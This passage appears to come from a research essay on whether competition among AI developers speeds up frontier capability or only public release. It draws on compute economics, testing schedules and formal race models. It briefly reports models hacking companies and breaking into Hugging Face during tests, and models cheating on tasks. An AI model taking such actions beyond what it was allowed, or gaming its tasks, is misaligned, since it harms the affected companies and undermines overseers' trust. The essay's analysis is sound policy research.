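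Even a perfect index would compare only the models, not the compute used to run them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's suggestion that AI companies apply something like 10,000 times more compute to their models than ordinary users do. The number is a loose guess, but a company that can run thousands of copies of a model on a problem can do more than a subscriber with the same model.

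These limits may partly explain why the measured gap was only about two months when the Axios article described "far more powerful" models. Timing may explain more of the difference. METR's data on models stop in the early autumn, while Axios' sources spoke in November about two companies, one of which METR had not examined. The measured gap is therefore good evidence about Anthropic up to September, but weak evidence about how far ahead either company was by the end of the year.

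### Why racing might widen the gap

Patel (2026), a podcast host, predicted in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the capability gap between internal and released models will grow by default. He pointed out that when progress is faster, the same wait produces a larger gap. He also suspected that the wait itself will get much longer, because releasing models will have more drawbacks and fewer benefits for the leading company.

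Releasing a model to the public takes work that using it internally does not. A developer must build a user interface and classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. It must arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with lawyers and publicity. It must also train the model for tasks of little use in AI research, such as making animated videos or designing slides. Patel argued that this effort slows recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A company racing to achieve that would rather put the effort into its next model.

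The rewards shrink because a company expects to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling slightly more access to its current models. Patel also saw a political risk in releasing models. He thought AI was only a year or two from automating some office jobs from start to finish. Once each release threatens another group of workers, companies may fear a public or government reaction that they could avoid by keeping new models internal.

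Internal use seems to require less preparation than public release. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic has acknowledged that its models lacked the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. These tests don't establish how the companies protect models in everyday work, but they show that a developer can run a model before finishing or switching on everything a public release would need.

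Patel himself argued that the problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it should solve before letting the model build its successor. A company that had already solved all of these problems would have less work left before a release. His prediction therefore assumes that racing companies will often skip this work.

The value of internal use is rising too. Anthropic staff informally reported that the company's internal models made them about 12 times as productive, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The figure was about 5 with Mythos 5 in June, according to 新智元. These are workers' own impressions, and research also depends on computing power, so the company's overall progress has sped up far less. But even a much smaller effect would give a developer a strong reason to start using a model as soon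 as it can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that competition strongly encourages companies to use their most capable systems internally, including for work they consider too strategically important to expose.

A company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time, so none of this is yet a reason to delay release. The wait gets longer only if selling the model takes resources away from research. A lawyer's work on a launch takes little from research, but researchers who spend a month improving slide design might otherwise have spent it training models. Computing power is probably the most important shared resource, because a chip serving customers can't run an experiment at the same time.

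Releasing a model can also help rivals catch up, because they can use it to automate their own research or train their models on its answers, a method called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but still leans toward releasing. It is also the clearest way competition could lengthen the wait between training and release, because a company with no rivals wouldn't have this reason to delay. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If that works, the company can sell a model while giving competitors less help.

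### What pulls models out

Revenue helps pay for the race to be first, although Patel compares the two as alternatives. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd described a cycle in which more revenue pays for more compute. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 that Todd covered, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. A company that stopped releasing better models would put its revenue growth at risk while its rivals kept buying chips.

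Customers can leave quickly if a rival sells something better. After DeepSeek launched R1, Altman promised to bring releases forward, which suggests that OpenAI took this danger seriously. Todd also mentioned fierce competition from open-source models, which pushes prices down. An aging public model is likely to lose value fastest under that pressure, so its owner needs to replace it.

Investors also want evidence of growth, and Anthropic had recently gone public when the Axios article appeared. Releases probably help with recruitment too, since a researcher choosing between employers can try a public model but has to rely on the company's claims about an internal one. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either consideration affects a launch date.

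A company can satisfy much of this demand without releasing its best model. The Riemann proof impressed people who had no access to the Claude version behind it, and investors and job candidates presumably noticed it. Mills described a possible future in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science or mathematics.

Developers can also use a withheld model to improve the ones they sell. dprkay noticed that scores for Anthropic's Opus models were rising by almost 35 points a year, faster than those for its Mythos models. One possible explanation is that Anthropic was distilling Mythos into Opus. If so, customers got part of the benefit of Mythos sooner, and Anthropic could earn money from it while keeping Mythos itself restricted. To compete, a company has to sell something at least as good as its rivals' products,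 which may be much weaker than its best model.

### When each force wins

Even a company that cares only about being first may have reason to release. Suppose that preparing a release and serving customers would delay its next model by ten days, but that the extra revenue would pay for compute that brings the model forward by twenty. Releasing would then bring the next model forward by ten days overall. Making victory more valuable doesn't change this, because the company still gets the model sooner by releasing. Patel's conclusion holds only if the release delays the next model by more time than its revenue saves.

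How much a company gains by releasing a model early depends heavily on how far away it thinks the decisive advance is. A new data center takes a long time to build, so money earned this month may do little for a model due in three months but a great deal for one due in three years. Companies can speed this up by renting chips or borrowing against future sales, if chips and loans are available. The incentive to release models for revenue should therefore be strongest while the decisive advance seems years away. If developers come to believe it is months away, the case for holding models back gets much stronger.

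The size of a company's lead over its nearest rival also matters, and a smaller lead can either shorten or lengthen the wait. A company whose public model already beats everyone else's can withhold a better one without losing many customers. Once a rival releases a model comparable to the withheld one, the leader has much less to protect by keeping its model private and more sales to lose. Close competition for customers should therefore shorten the wait. But if the closest rivals are all racing to automate AI research, and each expects a release to help the others, they may all withhold their best models. Customers would then have no better model to switch to, so each company would lose fewer sales by waiting.

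The 2026 record fits a mixture of these conditions. Anthropic withheld Mythos for months but kept selling strong models. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was slightly smaller than the average gap of the previous seven months, so the scores don't yet show the widening that Patel predicted. His argument is mostly about a later stage, when AI does more of the research and a company's own use of a model is worth more to it than customers would pay.

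## By what routes could competition bring the capability itself forward?

Competition can bring the capability forward only by changing how developers build models, because releasing a finished model sooner does not make the next one exist sooner. It could bring in more researchers or more money for compute. It could also lead developers to drop safety work that delays the next model, or to use each new model for AI research immediately.

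### Money for compute

Investors may pay for more compute because they fear owning the company that loses. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run large cloud data centers. Their capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the expected total for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Developers also compare themselves with rivals to attract investors. OpenAI told investors how much more compute it had than Anthropic, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

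Investors don't always reward the biggest spender. In April 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. Anthropic then sped up its own spending, which reached nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. You also found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had also committed to $895.4 billion of future compute.

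Product revenue is the other source of money. Miles Brundage had said that its growing importance would show in data centers taking a larger share of Nvidia's revenue, and their share soon grew. ChatGPT's launch set off an investment boom, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $11.6 billion and spending $5.6 billion on compute, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

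Revenue is weaker evidence about competition than investors' fear is, because a company with no rivals could charge each customer more and spend the proceeds on chips. Competition increases the compute that revenue funds only if it makes developers sell sooner, or spend more of what they earn, than a monopolist would.

### From spending to time

A simple formula converts extra compute into time. Suppose that the compute used to train the largest model grows g-fold every year, and that some milestone arrives when training compute reaches a fixed level. If competition makes training compute k times larger at every date, then:

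years saved = ln k ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4), doubling it (k = 2) brings the milestone forward by six months, because compute would otherwise have taken that long to double. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, puts g at 5 since 2020. At that rate compute doubles in 5.2 months, so doubling it brings the milestone forward by only that much.

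Competition may instead raise the growth rate, in which case the time saved increases the longer the faster growth lasts. The table shows how long it would take, at different growth rates, to reach a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's training compute. It also shows how fast spending would have to grow each year to sustain each rate, assuming chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2023.

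| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in spending | Years to the milestone | Delay compared with 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3.4× | 4.3 | none |
| 4× | 2.7× | 5.0 | 8 months |
| 3× | 2.0× | 6.3 | 2 years |
| 2× | 1.3× | 10.0 | 5.7 years |

The top row is close to the actual record. Nobody has measured which of the other rows best describes a world with less competition, but the differences between them are large. If developers without rivals would only have doubled their spending on training each year, competition brings this milestone forward by two years.

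These calculations assume that growth stays constant, that the extra compute reaches the leading developer, and that the milestone depends on training compute alone. The last assumption is the most doubtful because developers also find better algorithms, which yield more capability from the same compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The paper assumes that the time horizon of a developer's models depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The developer improves that efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute, and improvements may get harder to find. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From these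 premises, the paper derives that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate would come seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. METR has since measured much faster growth than the trend they extrapolated, so these dates are outdated, but the relation between compute and delay may still hold.

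The evidence for that relation is limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as their model predicts, but leveled off somewhat among the largest models, which would make the delays longer. Their model also assumes that experiments, not researchers' work, limit progress on algorithms. When they added human researchers to it, halving the growth rate of compute cut the growth rate of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. That version still leaves out the possibility that AI systems take over the research and make rapid progress without more chips.

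How much time a doubling of compute saves also depends on where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a wide margin of error. If algorithms would improve that fast regardless of compute, a one-off doubling of compute would bring a milestone forward by only about three months. If the improvement comes from experiments that need compute, the doubling would also speed up algorithms, and the milestone would come about five months sooner.

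### When money can't buy chips

Extra money takes time to become extra compute. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. In the meantime, developers can get more compute mostly by outbidding other users for existing chips.

AI developers can bring capability forward without any new factories by outbidding other users for chips and moving those chips to frontier work. They still have many chips to bid for. Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent. Bidding also raises prices, and the cost of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

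The top two developers can't increase their computing power faster than the world total for long. If they start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80 percent of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch AI calculated that for their compute to grow fourfold a year from then on, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

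Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer, which has contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects this to stop helping around 2027, when runs reach about nine months and extending them further would not make economic sense.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth. More eager investors would therefore matter mainly for milestones several years away.

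### More researchers and parallel attempts

Competition can also bring more people into AI research and lead several laboratories to try different approaches to the same problem. Suppose an advance depends on a new idea, and one team has a 30 percent chance of finding it in a given year. If two equally good teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 51 percent. If both try the same things, the second team adds much less.

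Finding advances does seem to take developers a lot of searching. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, took only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. It explained that companies at the frontier have many plausible directions to explore and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work. A rival could bring an advance forward by trying a direction the leader has neglected, but not by repeating the leader's published results a few months later.

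Competition for researchers increases their total number only if high pay attracts people from other work or persuades more students to train, and training takes years. Mark Zuckerberg offered enormous pay packages to some of the people he wanted for Meta's AI laboratory, according to Epoch AI, but a researcher who moves there from OpenAI was already working in the field.

The version of the forecast with human researchers gives a rough idea of how much extra staff would help. Whitfill and colleagues used estimates in which doubling a developer's research staff would eventually make its algorithms about 1.55 times as efficient. If compute grows fivefold a year and staff 1.6-fold, that doubling brings a milestone forward by about two months. The estimate is based on OpenAI's past growth and treats all staff as alike, so it could greatly understate the effect of one brilliant recruit or overstate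 that of fifty average ones. The gain is also smaller if new staff have to share the existing chips for their experiments.

### Safety work and the critical path

When a developer skips a test, the next model arrives sooner only if the test was on the critical path, the chain of steps in which any delay postpones the final result.

Take a developer that spends six months training each model and three months testing it. It wants to reach its fifth model, and competition persuades it to skip the tests on the first four. What it gains depends entirely on when it used to start each training run:

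| When the next training run starts | Fifth model exists, with tests | Fifth model exists, without tests | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the previous model's tests | Month 42 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| During the previous model's tests | Month 30 | Month 30 | None |

In the bottom row, each of the four models can still reach the public three months sooner. The shortened tests bring releases forward without affecting the capability date.

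Real schedules fall between the two. Testers may use chips that the next training run needs, or find a flaw that researchers must fix before continuing. But a company has good reason to overlap testing with the next training run, because otherwise its training staff and much of its hardware would stand idle for three months. Much of the testing that OpenAI reportedly cut in 2024 and 2025 came shortly before a launch, so those cuts are weak evidence that any later model existed sooner.

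Safety work that interrupts or delays training holds up the model itself, not just its release. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed a pretraining run for security work. If competitive pressure had led either company to skip its delay, the model could have existed earlier by up to the length of that delay. As developers move more of their safety checks into training, competition has more opportunity to speed up capability by leading them to skip those checks.

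Some safety measures use extra compute rather than time. OpenAI's new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the compute used for some reinforcement learning. Even if that overhead applied to all of the company's compute, the formula gives a delay of only about six weeks with g = 5. The delay would not accumulate from one model to the next, because a constant 20 percent overhead leaves the growth rate unchanged.

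Dropping safety work can also backfire. A model that cheats on its tasks is a poor research assistant, so a developer that stops looking for cheating may get less out of its own models.

### New models put to work on AI research

A developer that gives a new model to its researchers on the day training ends may finish the next model sooner than one that waits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

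Code is only one ingredient of a new model, so overall progress speeds up much less than coding does. Anthropic's staff estimated that an early version of Mythos made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold rise would less than double the pace.

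Competition, however, can claim credit for only part of any such speedup. A laboratory with no rivals would also want its best model to help with research. Competition matters to the extent that it makes staff adopt the model earlier or give it more chips. For earlier adoption, the gain is easy to work out:

months gained = months of earlier use × (speedup − 1)

If competition gets a model to researchers three months sooner and the model speeds up progress by 20%, the gain is about 18 days. If the model doubles the pace, the gain is three months. The next model then arrives sooner and can start helping sooner, so small gains may compound. This route was probably weak while models were mediocre assistants, and it gets stronger as they improve.

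Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence that competition motivates using AI to develop AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and noted the company's claim that it would otherwise lose to rivals. A prospectus both promotes the company and lists legal warnings, so the claim may be exaggerated in either direction.

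A shortage of compute could block this route, as could researchers' distrust of the models' work. Governments could also block it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A binding limit would apply no matter how hard companies were competing.

### What pulls the other way

Competition also uses up resources that could have gone into the next model. The largest of these is probably the compute that developers use to serve customers. Epoch AI reported OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2025. Epoch AI also has 2025 figures for Anthropic, and Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, also gives figures for the company.

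| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion (69%) | $1.8 billion (31%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | About $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

A developer that splits its compute evenly between research and customers could double its research compute if it stopped serving customers, which would equal about five months of growth at current rates. Anthropic uses less than a third of its compute to serve customers, so it would gain at most three months. Either company would have to give up its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers were paying about twice its entire compute bill, so over several years serving them almost certainly pays for more research compute than it takes away.

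Developers can also learn from how customers use a model. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, simulates two competing economies in which deploying AI both improves the technology and pays for more hardware. In some simulations, these effects were enough to turn a modest lead into lasting dominance, even without AI that improves itself. The simulations assume AI that can fully replace human workers, so they illustrate how release could lead to later gains in capability but don't measure how much it does so today.

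Duplicated work may slow progress more than serving customers does. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 put the total compute of five leading developers at 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had the most, with 1.7 million. A single laboratory with all of it would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, a difference equivalent to about nine months under the formula. Competition therefore has to attract at least 3.5 times as much total compute as a single laboratory would before the leader has more than that laboratory would have had.

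Competition may well have brought the capability forward, since a comfortable monopolist might never have persuaded investors to pay for such an expansion. But a monopolist would not have paid five teams to discover the same trick, and its researchers could have shared the results of every failed experiment.

Secrecy makes the duplication worse. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because the evidence could speed up other developers, which suggests the company believed rivals would have to work out the same things themselves without it. But secrecy slows followers more than the leader. It delays the date the capability first arrives only if a follower would have overtaken the leader or the leader would have learned something useful from the others.

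Finally, a company under pressure to sell may move researchers to products. If a fifth of them moved permanently, the delay would be about three weeks, based on the same estimates that doubling research staff saves two months. The delay could be much longer if the company moved its best people, or made the move just before a difficult advance.

### When a release provokes rivals

A launch can speed up other laboratories even if the company keeps its methods secret, because it shows competitors that an ability is possible and investors that people will pay for it. The release date of one model can therefore affect the capability dates of other laboratories' later models.

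Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race, and used it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when the best public models had nearly caught up with Claude.

If an early launch of Claude had the same effect as ChatGPT's launch, the investment boom might have begun about six months sooner. If all growth in compute had also moved forward, later milestones would have arrived up to six months sooner. The real effect would probably have been smaller, because chipmakers could not have expanded immediately and Anthropic was little known. In any case, holding Claude back could delay the boom only until someone else launched something similar.

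In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the same problem for a company that does release its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that a developer can raise the whole industry's safety standards by example, and that this works better when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). The admission carries some weight because it counts against his own company's strategy. He judged that the strategy had been worth it overall, but he did not estimate the size of the acceleration or explain how it works.

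The remark is about the effect of one leading company, which is probably smaller than the effect of competition as a whole. If Anthropic had stayed behind, OpenAI and Google would still have been competing with each other.

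## What do formal models of races say about each date?

Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races since at least 2013. Each model specifies who is racing, what they can choose, and what they stand to gain or lose. The modeler then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choices. A model can show competition bringing a date forward only if it includes a date that the players' choices can change, and some of the best-known models have no such date.

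### Winners without dates

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams that each want to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the teams hate losing to each other.

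Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 1, and enmity is also 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.6. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the higher score wins. If both take every precaution, which is a safety level of 1, they score −0.2 and −0.4, so A wins and its AI is safe. But if B cuts its safety to 0.5, its score rises to 0.1 and it beats A. That gives A a reason to cut its own safety.

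How far they cut depends on what they know. Take the case in which no team knows any capability, even its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes the AI riskier if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1 in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

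Two teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would choose 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know more, which give these results for the two-team example:

| What each team knows | Team A's safety | Chance of disaster in this race | Average chance over all such races |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 0.4 | 60% | 67% |
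| Both capabilities | 0.2 | 80% | 67% |

Team A wins in every row, as it would have if both teams had been careful, and the race changes only how much safety the winner gives up.

These results don't include arrival times. When neither team knows any capabilities, A's score rises from −0.2 to 0.3, but the model has no rule for converting a score into a date. A could finish in two years or twenty, and a day or a decade ahead of B, without changing the winner or the chance of disaster. If a reader added a rule that higher scores mean earlier completion, racing would bring AI forward only because of that assumption.

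*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) also leaves out time. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but the least restricted technology determines everyone's risk of catastrophe. If a small advantage is decisive enough, all players drop their restrictions completely, even if they care far more about survival than about winning.

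Polborn found that recklessness can be worst with two players, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many players. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams increase the danger in most cases. The two models differ on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous, and neither can show whether it makes the race faster.

### When do companies and states launch?

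Askell and colleagues argued, without equations, that competition leads AI companies to spend less on safety tests. They assumed that coming second is worth less than coming first, and third less than second. Speed is then worth more to a company with rivals than to one without, so safety tests look like a worse investment. If every company cuts back, each ends up in roughly the position it would have had anyway, but with a riskier system.

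The paper acknowledges that being first may not be much of an advantage. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that they often do better. The assumption that matters most for dates, stated in a footnote, is that spending on responsible development adds less to speed than other spending does. The argument holds whether companies put the savings into the next system or only skip tests on a finished one, so it can't show whether competition brings forward powerful AI itself or only its release.

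Models of races between countries are often about safety too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as a study of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. A finding about that investment doesn't give an arrival date for powerful AI unless the modeler also specifies how safety work affects the speed of development.

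*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, comes closer to the release claim. In its model, two states gradually and unpredictably learn more about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or go ahead with a version of it. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. A state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy may gamble on a version it doesn't yet understand. A state that is far behind is less dangerous, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners.

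In this model, rivalry can change the date when a state builds a version and tries to use it, because the state may wait less time for knowledge. That date combines parts of the capability date and the release date. The players choose how long to wait for knowledge, but they can't make it arrive faster. Competition leads them to act sooner on what they know, which is closer to skipping tests than to speeding up research.

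The release claim is easy to model separately. Suppose a company has a finished system that is certain to fail if released untested, and each month of testing halves the chance of failure. The company earns nothing if the system fails, and delay costs it a constant share, h, of its expected earnings each month. The best length of testing is:

months of testing = ln(1 + 0.69 ÷ h) ÷ 0.69

If delay costs 1 percent a month, the company should test for about six months. If a rival also has a 10 percent chance each month of taking the whole market, the expected monthly cost of delay, h, rises to 11 percent and the best testing period falls to about three months. In this example, competition halves the lag between building the system and releasing it, but doesn't change the date the system is built.

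### One budget for speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, include an arrival date in their model. Firms race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each divides its limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it is less likely to be first and AGI arrives later.

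In one formal model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so total speed rises. The chance that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives rises too. In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival date forward.

A simplified version shows where the first result comes from. Suppose AGI would take one year on average if the whole industry spent its entire budget on speed. There are n equal firms, and each spends a share, a, of its budget on speed and the rest on safety, so the average wait is 1 ÷ a years. The first firm to reach AGI wins a prize if its system is safe, which has a probability of 1 − a. If the system isn't safe, everyone gets nothing. Firms discount future prizes by 12.5 percent a year.

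A firm that moves money to speed raises its chance of winning the race but lowers the chance that its AGI is safe. It also gives up some of its own chance of winning later, because the race is more likely to end now. In equilibrium these effects balance:

1 ÷ a − 1 ÷ (1 − a) = (1 ÷ n) ÷ (0.125 + a)

The right-hand side is the chance of winning later that the firm gives up. A firm with no rivals would have won eventually anyway, so hurrying only gets it the prize sooner. A firm with many rivals takes most of its extra chance of winning from them. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as n grows, and firms spend more on speed:

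| Number of firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 38% | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 43% | 2.3 years |
| 5 | 46% | 2.2 years |
| Very many | 50% | 2.0 years |

The total amount of money is the same in every row. Most of the acceleration comes from adding the first rival, and later entrants make much less difference.

In the simplified version, if two firms each get twice the resources, the average wait falls from 2.6 years to 1.4, and the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 38 to 36 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. The effect reverses at a critical market size, below which AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms and above which the payoff is negative. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the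 paper's authors work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then spend on safety as well as speed.

Above the critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to be bad for them. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more caution does better, because its rivals slow down too. The expected arrival date can therefore become earlier or later even if the number of competitors stays the same.

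### What the single budget assumes

The link between less safety and earlier arrival comes from the single budget. Across the industry:

total speed = total resources − total safety

In these models, competition leads firms to move money from safety to development. The modelers derived this shift from the firms' incentives, but they assumed that the money moved would speed up development.

In practice, only some cuts to safety speed up development, because skipping a test doesn't bring the next model forward unless the test was delaying it. In the simplified version, going from one firm to three cuts safety spending from 75 to 57 percent of the pool. If firms could use all of the money they cut for speed, the wait would fall from 4.0 years to 2.3, but if they could use only a tenth of it, the same cut would shorten the wait to 3.7 years. Firms would then also have less reason to make the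 cut.

The simplified version also assumes that three firms, each with a third of the resources, can together do as much as one firm with all of them. If more than about 40 percent of the three firms' work on speed duplicated one another's, AGI would arrive later than with a single firm, even though they spend a larger share of their resources on speed.

The model keeps the pool of resources fixed, so it also leaves out any extra investment that competition attracts. Its finding about resources per firm implies that such investment would bring AGI forward, but the model doesn't show that competition attracts it, so that claim needs separate evidence.

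### Accelerating without arriving sooner

In RAND's model of the international race, countries can choose an "Accelerated" strategy, but choosing it doesn't bring AGI forward. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less weight on reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI. The winner gets a benefit, A, and the other country gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later.

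If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than 50 percent. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. This loss is the same whether one or both accelerate, and it applies even if the careful country wins. A country therefore gains no safety by holding back once its rival has accelerated.

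Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 30 percent and c is 10. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerated | 66 | 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever:

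(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left-hand side is 16 in this example. If the cost of acceleration were 30 instead of 10, neither country would want to accelerate alone. Both could then stay with the baseline if each trusted the other to do the same, but mutual acceleration would still be an equilibrium.

This version of the game does not include time. Abraham and colleagues also built a version with many rounds, in which AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round. If that chance is 20 percent, AGI takes five rounds on average, whether both countries accelerate or neither does. Acceleration changes who is likely to win and how dangerous the result is, but not the expected date.

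The expected date can still affect whether the countries race. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the benefits from ordinary AI progress matter more, so cooperation is easier to sustain as long as those benefits are higher for countries that cooperate.

Abraham and colleagues listed the fixed chance among the model's limitations and suggested that it could change as knowledge accumulates. The capability claim would need the chance to rise specifically when countries accelerate. If it rose from 20 to 25 percent, the average wait would fall from five rounds to four, but again the modeler would have assumed that effect.

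### Firms that choose their own pace

Several models from 2026 treat the pace of development as a choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives explicit dates. In its model, three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to devote to research into new capabilities. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

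In the model, racing laboratories take 18 months to get from the first kind of AI to the second. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined payoff, they would take 69 months. Both figures measure the time to reach a capability, because the model has no separate release date.

However, the 18 months is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that laboratories moving at that pace spend half of their compute on research, then adjusted how strongly the contest rewards speed until racing laboratories would choose that share. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how fast laboratories race, only how much slower they would go under a common rule if the other assumptions hold.

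The slower figure is also more extreme than it may seem. Gan's formula for the arrival date is:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ x)

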